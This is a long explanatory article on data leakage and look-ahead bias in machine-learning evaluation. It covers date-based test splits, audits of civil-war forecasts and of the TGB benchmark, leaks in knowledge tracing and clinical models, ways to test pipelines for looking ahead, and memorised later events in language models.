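The remedy is to repeat the test with a moving date. The service trains on everything up to the end of March and tests on April, then trains on everything up to the end of April and tests on May, and so on. Ji and colleagues recommend following the timeline this way, with weekly steps as one option. In the extreme case, the model predicts each choice as it comes, then learns from it before predicting the next. This requires a model that can learn step by step, which many published models can't do.

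### A gap for outcomes that take time

The music service counts a subscriber as cancelled if she leaves within 30 days after the date of her row in the data. It trains on rows dated up to 31 May and tests on rows from 1 June onwards. But the label for 31 May depends on what she does from 1 to 30 June. If she leaves on 14 June, her training row for 31 May and her test row for 1 June are both labelled "cancelled". The two outcome windows share 29 of their 30 days, so a model that has learned to identify her from her history can reuse the training label to predict the test label.

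The service needs a gap as long as the outcome window. The last row whose label depends only on May or earlier is the one for 1 May, so the service has to drop the rows for the 30 days from 2 to 31 May. This includes the rows of subscribers who had already left by the end of May, even though their outcome is known. If those rows were kept, the last weeks of training would contain only cancellations, because a subscriber can't be labelled as having stayed until the full window has passed.

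### Fitting everything on the training period

The data must be split before any step that learns from it. If the service fills in missing ages with an average, it must calculate that average from the training period and use the same number in the test period. The rule also applies to scaling and choosing features. Suppose the service screens 5,000 listening statistics and keeps the 20 that best separate leavers from stayers over the whole year. Some will qualify by luck, and they will do well in the test months because those months helped to select them. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured leakage across 2,047 datasets and found that this effect grows with the number of features.

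If the cutoff date moves, the service must refit every step that depends on past data each time. In *Ocean4Rec* (2026), a study of recommendations for a video service, one cutoff applies to the personality profiles of viewers, the lists of candidate films and the scores on those lists. All three use data up to 31 March 2026, and the test runs from 1 to 27 April. The study does not claim to have restored the film catalogue exactly as it stood on 31 March, so some film descriptions may be newer.

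### The civil war forecasts

Predictions of civil war show how much these errors can matter. Wars are collective decisions, but researchers test forecasts of them in the same way as forecasts of individual decisions. Political scientists use facts such as a country's income and exports to predict whether it will have a civil war in a given year. They long relied on logistic regression, a simple formula that weights each factor. Then several papers reported that more flexible methods, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), did far better.

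Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers on civil war prediction published from January 2016 to May 2021. They found 12 that used separate test data and shared all their code and data. They found errors in four of these, the only four that claimed an advantage for the flexible methods.

David Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) reported an AUC of 0.94 for a random forest that predicted war or peace. Over 95% of the values in their test data were missing, and 70 of the model's 90 variables were blank in every test row. They filled in the missing values with a program that processed the training and test data together and used the outcome as an input. The filled-in test values therefore contained information about the outcomes the model was supposed to predict.

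Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) reused a dataset that Muchlinski's team had released after a program filled in its missing values. Colaresi and Mahmood split their data by date and tested on the years after 1988, but the program had already mixed information from the two periods. Aaron Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) made a different mistake by giving their models variables that described the war itself, such as its estimated duration, which was blank unless a war had begun.

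The table gives the best score of each kind of model before and after Kapoor and Narayanan's corrections. The scores are AUCs, except in the last row, which gives the share of correct predictions.

| Paper | Flexible, reported | Regression, reported | Flexible, corrected | Regression, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
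| Wang | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Aaron Kaufman and colleagues | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

The claimed advantage almost disappeared. In the last paper, a rule that repeats each country's outcome from the year before scored 0.975, slightly better than either model in the table. The models predicted whether a war was under way, not whether one would start, and wars often last for years.

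Wang and the Kaufman team mistakenly trained their models on data that included later years than those they predicted. They used cross-validation, which shuffles the rows and tests on each portion in turn. The Kaufman team also used each country's population and income from the year in question, which a war could already have changed. Kapoor and Narayanan replaced these with earlier values and repeated both tests with a split at 1988. In Wang's data, the best flexible model's score fell from 0.82 to 0.77 and the best regression's from 0.81 to 0.80, which put the regression ahead. In the Kaufman data, the date split made no substantial difference.

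The most damaging error, filling in missing values using the training and test cases together, had nothing to do with dates. To isolate it, Kapoor and Narayanan simulated 2,000 undated cases with one economic variable, deleted some of its values and filled the blanks with the same program, again using all the cases together. The more values they deleted, the more accurate the model appeared. Kapoor and Narayanan don't endorse testing on data that are 95% blank, so even the corrected 0.64 in the first row is poor evidence of how well anyone can predict wars.

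### Leakage or real change?

If a model scores 0.80 on a random split and 0.74 on a global time split, leakage may not account for all of the 0.06 difference, because people's behaviour also changes over time. If the service raised its prices in June, a model trained on spring data would do worse in the summer even without leakage. The click study supports this explanation, because leakage alone would be unlikely to make the random split's advantage disappear from one day to the next. *From Leakage to Fidelity* (2025), which compares ways of testing forecasts of how widely posts and papers spread, also finds that the data change over time, apart from any overlap between training and test data.

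A global split also often leaves less data for training. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* controls for this by comparing the moving-date test with one that uses shuffled rows and training sets of the same sizes, so the difference between the two doesn't depend on the amount of data. That difference varied across fields and was absent for currency markets. But the shuffled rows contain both later information and examples of later behaviour, so this comparison can't separate leakage from change either.

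A better comparison uses the same test decisions for both models, as Ji and colleagues did, and the same amount of training data. The service would train one model only on data from before the test, and a second on the same data with some randomly chosen rows replaced by rows from after the test. It would test both on the same summer's decisions. If the second consistently did better, its advantage would come from data that a live model couldn't have had.

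The objection matters less to someone who wants to know how a model will perform next month. A live model has to cope with changing behaviour, so the lower score is the better forecast, provided that several test dates give similar results.

### What a clean split leaves open

A date split controls only what goes into the service's own training data. If the service builds on a model that someone else trained, such as a language model, that model's training data may include information from the test period.

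A split also doesn't stop researchers from reusing the same test period. Suppose the service tries 100 worthless versions of its model on the same 400 decisions, half of them cancellations. Each version should get about 50% right, but the best of the 100 will typically reach about 56% by luck. Trying several measures gives a model more chances to look good by luck. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* compared logistic regression with a random forest on 100 datasets using six common measures, and on 31% of the datasets the winner depended on the measure. The service should therefore choose its settings and its measure on the validation period, and run the test once. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that, where possible, an impartial third party keep the test data secret. A company that has used up its test period can wait a month and test on the new decisions.

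Finally, splitting rows by date does not remove future information from the values inside them. If the service built its rows from today's table, the "closing" flag on cancelled accounts would appear on both sides of 1 June, and the model would score higher on the test by relying on it.

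## When does a past choice become something the model may know?

People's earlier choices are often the best guide to their next one, and a model may use them. But the result of a choice can become known long after the date on the record. In the online shop's log, Chloe bought an espresso machine on 20 July and cups on 5 August. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days and wants to predict, on 5 August, whether she will send the cups back. The model may use the fact that she bought the machine, but not that she kept it, because she could still return it until 19 August. On 5 August the shop knew only that she had not returned it in the first 16 days.

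An analyst who builds the test in October finds "kept" in the row dated 20 July. If the test program supplies past results by order date, the model receives "kept" two weeks early. This form of the outcome path is easy to miss because the value describes an earlier choice, not the one the model has to predict. A date split doesn't prevent it, because the leak happens during the test, when the program uses the results of earlier decisions as inputs for predicting later ones.

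### An audit of a public benchmark

The Temporal Graph Benchmark (TGB) is a public collection of datasets on which researchers compare models of changing networks. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*, a preprint from November 2026, audits the four TGB datasets in which a model predicts how a user or nation will divide its activity among many options. Three cover the music genres users listen to, the subreddits (Reddit forums) they post in, and the crypto tokens they trade, and each holds between 18 and 73 million interactions. The fourth covers yearly trade in farm products between nations.

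The correct answer for each user and date, called the label, is the share of the user's activity that goes to each option. If a user posts six times in a chess forum and four times in a cooking forum, the label is 0.6 for chess and 0.4 for cooking. The model ranks the options and is scored with NDCG@10, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the user's real favourites fill the top ten places in the right order.

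The test program processes the data chronologically. At each date it collects the model's predictions, scores them, and immediately gives the model the correct labels to use as inputs for the next date. Simple methods that rely on these past labels had often beaten neural networks on the benchmark, and researchers had attributed this to the networks' design and training. The audit instead examined whether the labels could have existed when the methods used them.

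Its standard has two conditions. Let *y* be a label the model must predict and *p(y)* its prediction time. The model's inputs are interactions *r*, each with an event time *e(r)*, and earlier labels *y′*, each with an availability time *a(y′)*, which is the end of the period the label describes. The test is point-in-time correct if, for every *y*,

*e(r)* < *p(y)* for every interaction *r* the model has received, and

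*a(y′)* ≤ *p(y)* for every earlier label *y′* it has received.

The model may use only interactions from before the prediction time, and only labels whose period has ended by then. An interaction at exactly the prediction time is excluded because it may count towards the label being predicted, but a label whose period ends at that time is already complete and can be used. Both conditions assume that the system receives each interaction as soon as it happens, but real systems often receive them later.

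### Finding the day a label describes

Checking the second condition requires knowing when each label's period ends. According to TGB's documentation, labels in the three user datasets describe the week after their date stamp. To test this, the researchers sampled 20 dates and up to 300 users per date, and compared each label with the user's recorded activity on each of the 17 days around the stamp.

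For each day, they calculated how closely the label's proportions matched the activity and what fraction of the labelled users had been active at all. The second measure is more precise because a label exists only for users who were active during its period, so the fraction must be 100% on the right day.

The Reddit and crypto labels describe a single day, five days after the stamp, rather than a week. Both measures jumped on that day, whereas labels for a week would match all seven days about equally well. The code that generated the labels confirmed this. On Reddit, the similarity (1 for identical proportions) was 0.94 for that day and 0.62 for the documented week. The music labels also cover 24 hours, but those hours fall across two calendar days, possibly because of a time-zone conversion. The researchers therefore treated a music label as available only at the end of the later day, seven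 days after its stamp.

### The Reddit labels day by day

Consider a user who posts every day, and predictions made at midnight as each day begins.

| Stamp on the label | Day it describes | First prediction that uses it in TGB | First prediction that may use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 March | 9 March | 5 March | 10 March |
| 5 March | 10 March | 6 March | 11 March |
| 6 March | 11 March | 7 March | 12 March |
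| 7 March | 12 March | 8 March | 13 March |
| 8 March | 13 March | 9 March | 14 March |
| 9 March | 14 March | 10 March | 15 March |
| 10 March | 15 March | 11 March | 16 March |

On 10 March the model must predict where the user will post on 15 March. Each label describes where she posts five days after the date stamped on it. The model may use the label stamped 4 March, because it describes 9 March, which has just ended. But the program also supplies the labels stamped 5 to 9 March, which describe her posts from 10 to 14 March. A real forecaster would not have those five labels on 10 March, so the test gives the model information about 14 March, the day before the one it must predict, that would not be available in practice.

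The researchers corrected the program with two switches. One withholds every interaction timestamped at or after the prediction time. The other keeps each scored label in a queue until its period has ended, which takes six days for Reddit and crypto and seven for music. The users, dates and correct answers stay the same, so the old and new scores can be compared.

Both switches also have to be on during training. A model trained with early labels learns to rely on them, and would then do badly in a test without them, partly because the training and test conditions differ. Changing each label's timestamp to the end of its day would not be enough, because by then the model would have received all of that day's posts and could count them.

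### What the correction changed

The table gives scores before and after the correction. NAVIS, the leading learned model for this task, can run on either past labels or interactions.

| Method | Music | Reddit | Crypto |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the last label | 0.357 → 0.311 | 0.369 → 0.308 | 0.430 → 0.362 |
| Long-memory average of labels | 0.530 → 0.511 | 0.572 → 0.555 | 0.486 → 0.440 |
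| NAVIS with past labels | 0.527 → 0.501 | 0.569 → 0.549 | 0.513 → 0.439 |
| NAVIS with interactions | 0.520 → 0.520 | 0.552 → 0.552 | 0.444 → 0.444 |

Methods based on past labels lost 3% to 17% of their score on the three user datasets. Repeating the last label lost the most, 13% to 17%, because that method depends entirely on the newest label. Averages over a longer period lost less, and methods that used only interactions lost nothing. Most of the inflation in scores came from the last two days before the target. On Reddit, withholding those two days removed about 90% of the inflation for repeating the last label.

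The rankings of the eight methods tested also changed. Kendall's correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.59 on music, 0.69 on Reddit and 0.46 on crypto. NAVIS with past labels fell from a tie for first place to seventh on crypto, and from fourth to sixth on music and Reddit. Before the correction, NAVIS did better with past labels than with interactions on all three datasets. Afterwards it did better with interactions, by 0.020 on music, 0.003 on Reddit and 0.005 on crypto, so anyone following the old leaderboard would have picked the worse version.

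The trade data have a different fault. Every trade flow is stamped only with its year, and the program processes all of a year's flows before the model has to predict that year's label. A simple counter that adds up each country's trade since the last prediction therefore gets a perfect score of 1.000 without learning anything. Once the first switch withholds the same-year data, the counter can use only the previous year's data and scores 0.855, while NAVIS with interactions falls from 0.998 to 0.863. However, a model won't necessarily use the answer even when it is among the inputs. The audit cites a neural network, TGN, that gained only about 0.006 from the same leak.

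Some leaks are also harmless. On the user datasets, the program reads interactions in batches of 200, so before each prediction the model receives around 100 interactions that happened after the prediction time, in one case more than two hours after. Removing them changed the scores of two simple counters by at most 0.0002, because the day to be predicted is still five days away.

These results come from one recent preprint, and NAVIS is the only learned model the researchers re-tested. They kept the settings that NAVIS's developers chose under the old program, so new settings might raise its corrected scores. The correction doesn't invalidate learned models in general, since NAVIS, when it used interactions, still beat TGB's own moving average on music and Reddit, though not on crypto. But a blend of simple long-term averages, with only the weights fitted to data, did slightly better than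 NAVIS on all three. The exact gaps on Reddit are less certain because they depend on how much weight each post receives. The corrected scores may still be too high for methods that use past labels, since a real system would usually receive the day's totals some time after midnight.

### One answer stored as two

An outcome can also leak within a single moment. Tutoring software uses *knowledge tracing* to predict from a student's past answers whether they will get the next question right. Because there are usually far more questions than skills, many models replace each question with the skills it requires. Badran and Preisach (2025), in *Enhancing Knowledge Tracing through Leakage-Free and Recency-Aware Embeddings*, give the example of "4-2+3=?", which requires addition and subtraction. A correct answer becomes two entries, "addition: correct" and "subtraction: correct". A model that reads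 the entries in order sees the first before predicting the second, and the first reveals the second because both come from the same answer.

The model can therefore score well by recognising which entries belong together. Two entries from one question always have the same result. So if *r_i* and *r_j* are the results of an earlier and a later entry, then, given everything in the record before *j*,

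P(*r_j* = *r_i*) ≥ P(*i* and *j* come from the same question).

If the model can tell with 90% certainty that two entries share a question, it can copy the first result and be right at least 90% of the time. In real use, the student hasn't answered yet, so the model has no result to copy.

In a fair test, the model predicts each skill without the results of the question's other skills, and researchers then average the predictions. This is slow, so they do it only for the final test. They use the leaky entries to train their models and to choose between versions of a model.

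Badran and Preisach (2024), in *KTbench*, showed that this makes the models worse. In ASSISTments, a dataset of 4,163 students' records, they replaced every skill with two identical copies. The students, questions and answers stayed the same, but every question now offered a chance to copy. They then gave two well-known models the fair test. Both had learned to copy, and lost accuracy when they no longer could. The AUC of DKT, an early neural network for this task, fell from 0.697 to 0.633, and that of AKT, a newer model, fell from 0.737 to 0.646.

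The leaky method gives the opposite impression. During training, DKT scored much higher on the data with copied skills than on the original data, so someone relying on those scores would have thought the model had improved.

To fix this, they hide the result in every entry of a question except the last. The sum above becomes "addition: hidden" and "subtraction: correct". When the model predicts the subtraction entry, its input shows that the question also involves addition, but not whether the student got it right. The model can still use the results of all earlier questions. The table gives the updated AUC scores from the 2025 paper.

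| Model | ASSISTments | ASSISTments with copied skills | Duolingo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DKT | 0.699 | 0.631 | 0.652 |
| DKT with hidden results | 0.719 | 0.716 | 0.868 |
| AKT | 0.733 | 0.636 | 0.702 |
| AKT with hidden results | 0.754 | 0.755 | 0.881 |

With the results hidden, the copies barely reduce performance. The gains are largest on data from Duolingo, a language-learning app, where each exercise involves 2.7 skills on average, compared with 1.2 in the original ASSISTments data. Closing the leak may not explain all of that gain, because the model can also use the hidden entries to identify which skills belong to the same question. Another leak-free version of AKT, which averages a question's skills into one entry, reached only 0.768 on Duolingo. The experiment with copied skills is better evidence of the leak's effect, since the copies add no information about the students.

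Unlike splitting the data by date, a strict time cutoff can separate two entries that come from one answer, but only if it uses the time of the answer and not the order of the entries in the file.

### Treatments that follow a suspicion

Some features reveal a decision that a person has already made but not yet recorded. The time condition doesn't rule out the antibiotics in the sepsis tool, for example. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 08:00, orders antibiotics at 08:20 and enters the diagnosis at 11:00. A model making a prediction about the diagnosis at 09:00 may use the order, because its event time and recorded time are both 08:20. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes leaks like this, from before the outcome is known, as subtler than leaks from afterwards.

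Researchers may even define the outcome partly by the treatment. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of the tool on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient showed signs of organ failure and a doctor had both ordered a culture (a laboratory test for infection) and given antibiotics. They suggest that the first version may have done poorly in earlier outside tests partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor.

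Wong and colleagues also checked whether the second version could predict sepsis before doctors acted. They rescored it using only predictions made before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, as they do when they suspect sepsis. The AUC range across the four systems fell slightly, from 0.82 to 0.92 before the restriction to 0.80 to 0.90 after it. This suggests that the tool mostly doesn't depend on those orders, although a doctor's suspicion could affect the data earlier, for example through more frequent checks.

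A chronological split can't remove this kind of feature, because doctors treat suspected illness in the test period just as they did in the training period. For example, the model that predicted high blood pressure partly from drugs used to treat it still scored very well when its makers tested it on data from the following year. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, De Moraes Batista and dos Santos, 2021) praised that test but criticised the model for leakage.

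A filter on timestamps fails when the data don't show when a value became known. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained three models to predict deaths in hospital from billing diagnosis codes alone. Hospitals finalise these codes only after a patient leaves. The researchers split 422,534 admissions by date and removed from the test set any patient who also appeared in the training data. The AUCs were still between 0.971 and 0.976. Some of the strongest predictors were codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care, which doctors usually could not have entered early in the stay.

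The database gives no times for the codes, so they cannot be filtered by time. Many hospital records flag conditions that were "present on admission", but this does not solve the problem because coders add the flag after they have assigned the codes. Some leaks are also hard to guess from a feature's name. One of the models relied considerably on a code for a minor eye injury. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors record such injuries when a patient has nothing more serious wrong, so the code may have indicated survival.

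They also reviewed published models built on this database and its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted something about a patient's current stay, 37 used codes from that same stay, although the documentation for both databases warns against it. They didn't measure how much those 37 models gained from the codes. Some of the codes may be harmless, since doctors know about diabetes or a broken leg from the start.

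Even correctly dated values can reveal the outcome if the records of the two groups cover different periods. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes studies that follow all patients from admission, but stop when the illness begins for those who develop it and at discharge for everyone else. A model can then identify the patients who did not develop the illness by events that typically come near the end of a stay, such as coming off a ventilator. The music service would make the same mistake if it ended each departing subscriber's history when she cancelled but continued everyone else's until December. It can avoid this by choosing prediction times the same way for both groups.

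Ramadan and colleagues advise researchers to fix the prediction time first, then check with people who know the work whether each value was known by then. This check would exclude the billing codes, but not the antibiotics ordered at 08:20, which the hospital already knew about at 09:00. If the purpose is to warn doctors before they suspect sepsis, the researchers have to drop the antibiotic feature or set the prediction time before the first order.

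## How can anyone check that a data pipeline does not look ahead?

A data pipeline is the series of programs that turns stored records into a model's inputs. Reading the code is an unreliable way to find leaks, because a join with the wrong time filter looks much like a correct one. Engineers get better evidence by running the pipeline in ways that make a leak visible.

### Change the future and recompute

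If a feature uses only what the company knew at prediction time, data that arrived later cannot affect it. An engineer can test this by computing the features for a past moment, then recomputing them on a copy of the database in which everything that arrived after that moment has been deleted or altered. If any value changes, the pipeline looked ahead.

*KONTOGRAPH* states the rule as an equation. For a feature *f*, a payment *e* at time *t* and the full set of events *E*,

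*f*(*e*, *E*) = *f*(*e*, { *e′* in *E* : time of *e′* < *t* }).

The first music subscriber cancelled on 5 March, and her prediction was due on 4 March at 09:00. The table shows five of her features as the pipeline computes them in April, first from the full database and then from two reduced copies. If someone has overwritten a value, deleting the new version restores the old one.

| Feature | Full database | Later event times deleted | Later recorded times deleted |
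| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed payments | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Category of last support call | cancellation risk | cancellation risk | billing question |
| Listening in the week of 2 March | 3 hours | 3 hours | blank |
| Final invoice issued | yes | no | no |
| Support calls in the past 30 days | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Deleting records by recorded time exposes four faulty features, including the count of failed payments, while deleting them by event time exposes only the invoice. The fourth failed charge has an event time of 3 March, so deleting by event time leaves it in the data and the pipeline still counts it. An engineer who mistakenly uses event time in the test will therefore miss the same mistake in the pipeline.

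The engineer should first run the pipeline twice on unchanged data, because a feature that uses random numbers can differ between runs without any leak. The test must also start from the raw tables. If the pipeline reads a yearly listening average that another program stored last week, both runs use the same average and the leak goes unnoticed.

Developers of trading software already use this kind of check. *Lookahead analysis*, from the documentation for the automated trading program Freqtrade, describes a command that runs a strategy over the whole price history, reruns it separately for each trade entry and exit, and compares the indicators. The command checks only signals that occurred during the test, so it can miss a faulty rule that was never triggered. Flox Foundation's *lookahead detector* scans trading code for suspicious patterns but misses leaks inside functions or in stored values.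 Its developers recommend also removing the last rows of data, rerunning the strategy and checking that the earlier signals stay the same.

A pipeline can pass such a test and still look ahead. In *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference*, Fonseca (2026) tried several detectors on 33 planted leaks. A detector that compares two runs missed 18 of them. Another, which processes the data in windows of different lengths and looks for disagreements, missed all 33. Fonseca built these cases to be difficult, so the figures don't show how often the detectors fail on ordinary pipelines.

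Fonseca's own checker found all 33 leaks. It works out when each value becomes available from the pipeline's description, without running the pipeline. It also rejects some harmless pipelines, because it must treat any operation it can't inspect as a possible leak. And it needs a schedule or table definition that fixes when each value becomes available. Fonseca proves that if those times depend on the data themselves, no program can certify every leak-free pipeline. This would apply to the music service if analysts could see a call note only after an agent marked the case as closed.

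### Log the latest record behind each feature

The alteration test compares values, so it can miss code that reads a late record if the record doesn't change the feature's value. Suppose the subscriber also phones on 6 March to ask for a refund, and one feature shows whether she has ever phoned support. Faulty code reads the later call, but the answer is "yes" with or without it. A log of the records the code reads would reveal the mistake.

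Lê and colleagues built such a log into their study of early warnings from students' online activity. After cutting every source table at the cutoff date and only then joining the tables, their program computes each group of features and notes the latest timestamp among the records it reads, which the researchers call the *provenance time*. For student *i*, feature group *g* and timestamps τ(*r*), this is

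*T*(*i*, *g*) = max { τ(*r*) : the program reads record *r* to compute group *g* for student *i* }.

The program halts if *T*(*i*, *g*) is later than the cutoff *t*. If the log uses recorded times, the music subscriber's faulty count of failed payments has a provenance time of 4 March at 14:00, five hours after the prediction, so the program would halt. If the log uses event times, the provenance time would be 3 March at 02:00 and the program would continue.

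The study covers 32,593 cases, each representing one student in one run of an Open University course. The student passed in 47.2% of cases and failed or withdrew in the rest. The researchers trained separate models at weekly cutoffs from day 7 to day 56. Under the strict rule, the best AUC rose from 0.715 on day 7 to 0.860 on day 56.

They then put the leaks back in to measure their effect. On day 7, the random forest scored 0.715 without leaks, 0.967 with all of them, and 0.962 with only the later assessment records, which are submissions and grades dated after the first week. Those records therefore accounted for most of the difference of about 0.25. The leaky model also scored higher on day 7 than the best strict model did on day 56, which could persuade a university that it can identify struggling students seven weeks earlier than it can.

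Even the strict scores may be too high, because they depend on the assumption that students' grades became visible on the day of submission. The researchers also split the students at random, so a model could learn from a later run of a course before predicting an earlier one. The provenance check doesn't detect this, because it covers the features but not the choice of training cases. It also misses any data that the program reads without logging, or that an earlier program combined and labelled with an old date.

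### Compute the features twice

Engineers can also write the feature code in two very different ways and compare the results. Pollard (2026) did this in *EdgeReMIND* for a model that predicts which link will form next in a changing network, based on how often and how recently similar links have appeared. For speed, the main program puts all the links, including those in the test period, into one large index sorted by time. To predict at time *t*, it finds *t* in the index and uses only the links before that point. A mistake in this lookup would let in future links.

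Pollard wrote a second program just for testing. It reads the links in order and keeps running counts, adding new links only after the prediction time has passed. The two programs share no code for computing features. On randomly generated streams of links, they produced identical values for all 15 features, down to the last bit. A leak in the index could have escaped this comparison only if the second program had reproduced it exactly.

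The music service could do the same by feeding its records to a second program in the order they arrived. That program would count three failed payments as of 09:00 on 4 March, while the faulty bulk version counts four. But if the engineers fed in the records in order of event time, both programs would count four. Computing a value twice is good at catching coding errors, but not a misunderstanding that both programs share.

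*KONTOGRAPH* generates three versions of each feature from a single definition, one for historical data, one for data streams and one for live predictions. This keeps training and live use consistent, but a definition that looks ahead would make all three versions wrong in the same way. The system therefore still needs the alteration test.

### Let software search for awkward cases

People who write tests by hand tend to cover the problems they have already thought of. *KONTOGRAPH* uses a testing library called Hypothesis, which generates many streams of payments and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. One set of tests compares the historical and live versions of every feature. Another replaces all events at or after a chosen time with different ones and checks that no earlier value changes. This check would catch a leak from a join, a time window or the order of events, so the engineer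 doesn't have to guess the source.

The tests found three defects that code review had missed. One query reported one past payment for an account that had none, because it counted an empty row returned by the database. The live version mixed up accounts' incoming and outgoing payments, because it stored both under the same key. And a running total could not leave out payments from the same millisecond as the payment being scored.

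According to the paper, all three errors would have inflated the reported accuracy, but the paper doesn't measure by how much. Only the same-millisecond error clearly lets in events from outside the permitted period, while the other two miscount past events. The paper's accuracy figures come from 1,562,860 simulated payments, which can expose faulty code but can't show how often a real bank's records arrive late or carry the wrong date.

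For the music service, useful test cases would include a subscriber with no history, one who cancels and rejoins on the same day, two records with the same timestamp, and a prediction on the morning the clocks change. The tests should run again whenever the pipeline or its data sources change, because a rule that was safe can suddenly start to leak, as Alfalah found with the electricity data.

### Warning signs in a model's results

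People often discover leaks because a result looks too good. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (Paz, 2025) used records of the first three semesters to predict dropout among 1,343 civil engineering students in Argentina. The first models had a perfect AUC of 1.00 in every test. An audit found two fields that gave away the outcome. One showed whether a student was still enrolled after the three semesters. None of those still enrolled dropped out, while 89.3% of the others did. The other field showed whether the student had graduated. Without these fields, the AUC was 0.978.

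That score may still be too high. The most important remaining feature was "LastActivityDate", with about three times the weight of the next. Paz describes the corrected data as limited to the first three semesters. But if this field holds the last activity on record rather than the last before the cutoff, it reveals roughly when each student left. Deleting all records after the cutoff and recomputing the field would show which date it holds.

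High accuracy can also have causes other than looking ahead. If 2% of subscribers cancel in a month, a model that predicts "stays" for everyone is right 98% of the time. Habit can also make choices easy to predict. In one of Pollard's datasets, drawn from a forum, 51.5% of the links in the test period joined a pair that had already been linked. His model uses only the number and dates of past links, yet it achieved the highest reported score on six of eight datasets.

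Testing a pipeline on data with nothing to predict rules out these explanations. In *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026), a trading pipeline with built-in look-ahead produced a statistically significant result on noise in 100% of simulations, compared with 6% for a random baseline. A data-mining pipeline did so in 99.3% of simulations when tested on the data it had mined, so success on noise can also come from picking the best of many attempts.

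The music service could run this test by simulating subscribers who cancel at random, letting its billing software process them, and then running the whole pipeline. Shuffling the "cancelled" labels in a finished table would not work, because the final invoices would no longer match the labels and the leak would disappear. Shuffling shows only whether a model beats chance, and *bioLeak* confirms in simulations that a clean model with real predictive power also does.

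A single dominant feature is another reason to check for a leak, and *bioLeak* includes a scan for features that are too closely tied to the outcome. But a feature can dominate without containing future information. On day 7 of the student study, total clicks accounted for about 57% of the total feature importance in one of the strict models. By day 56, the average assignment score was the most important feature, at about 62%, though it is free of future information only if the assumption about grades holds. A leak can also be spread over many fields, none of which stands out.

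A model that relied on future records will usually do worse once it makes live predictions. But accuracy can also fall because people's behaviour changes, or because the company acts on the warnings and persuades customers to stay. Launching the model can also alter it. When *KONTOGRAPH*'s developer converted a model to another file format, the average score changed by less than one ten-millionth, but the number of alerts rose by 12%, from 6,458 to 7,232. The new format rounded more coarsely, which pushed some scores over the alarm threshold. He found this by comparing the two versions on the test payments, and kept the original.

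The music service can narrow down the cause by saving the inputs of each live prediction and later recomputing them from its stored history. If the recomputed inputs contain information that the live model lacked, the historical pipeline leaks. If the two sets match, the engineers should look at changes in behaviour, the company's response to the warnings, and how they trained the model.

### Beyond the pipeline

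All four checks assume that the timestamps are correct. If an import error had given the fourth failed charge a recorded time of 3 March, the charge would remain after later records were deleted, pass the provenance check, and be counted by both of the separate programs. Software-generated cases wouldn't reveal the error, because the code would be handling the false date correctly. Comparing the data with an independent source can sometimes expose such errors, as when auditors compared the network benchmark's labels with users' daily activity.

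The checks also can't detect choices an analyst made after seeing the outcomes, such as the alarm threshold or the test month, because deleting the later records would still leave every feature unchanged.

These tests also can't detect what a language model learned from its training text, and Fonseca points out that inspecting the pipeline's code can't either. If the service uses a language model to rate how likely each caller is to leave, deleting everything after 4 March from the database won't change the rating for the 2 March call, even if the model was trained on later news.

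## Can a language model be kept from using what it learned about later events?

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, the model's parameters, until they capture which words and facts tend to occur together. If the collection contains both a report of a decision and later articles about how it turned out, the parameters connect the two. Restricting the model's inputs to a point-in-time snapshot does not remove that connection.

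*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) shows that a model can recall a later event from very little input. On 28 July 2020 the camera company Kodak announced a government loan of $765 million to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares traded about 318% higher. The three finance researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model with training data up to December 2023, only the company's name, its stock-market symbol and the date 29 July 2020. They asked whether the price had gone up or down, and allowed the answer "unknown". The model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. The prompt contained no news, so a snapshot would have had nothing to correct. Anyone who shows this model the original headline and asks whether the loan is good news can't tell whether a correct answer comes from judgement or memory.

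### Testing only after the training data end

Most developers publish a knowledge cutoff for their models. The obvious remedy is to test a model only on decisions people made after that date, though the model may still know a little about later events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that developers publish the cutoff to warn users about outdated answers, not to separate training data from test data. It may cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers then tune the model on people's preferences among its answers, which may be newer and contain some later information. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, see no evidence that such tuning extends what a model knows. Since developers tune their models differently, it may do so in some models and not in others.

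Later news can also reach a model through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. Anthropic's Claude.AI had a cutoff of November 2024, but its system prompt reportedly included the news that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to draw later knowledge out of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The August 2024 version gives October 2023 as its cutoff, and it reported no meeting when asked for the date Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. When the system prompt stated that its cutoff was November 2023, it answered that they had met on 15 November, a date first announced on 8 November. This looks like knowledge from after the cutoff, but Paleka and colleagues can't confirm it. The press was already discussing a November visit in October, and the model could have guessed the most likely day. Either way, its answer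 depended on the cutoff stated in the prompt, so questioning a model is a poor way to find where its knowledge ends.

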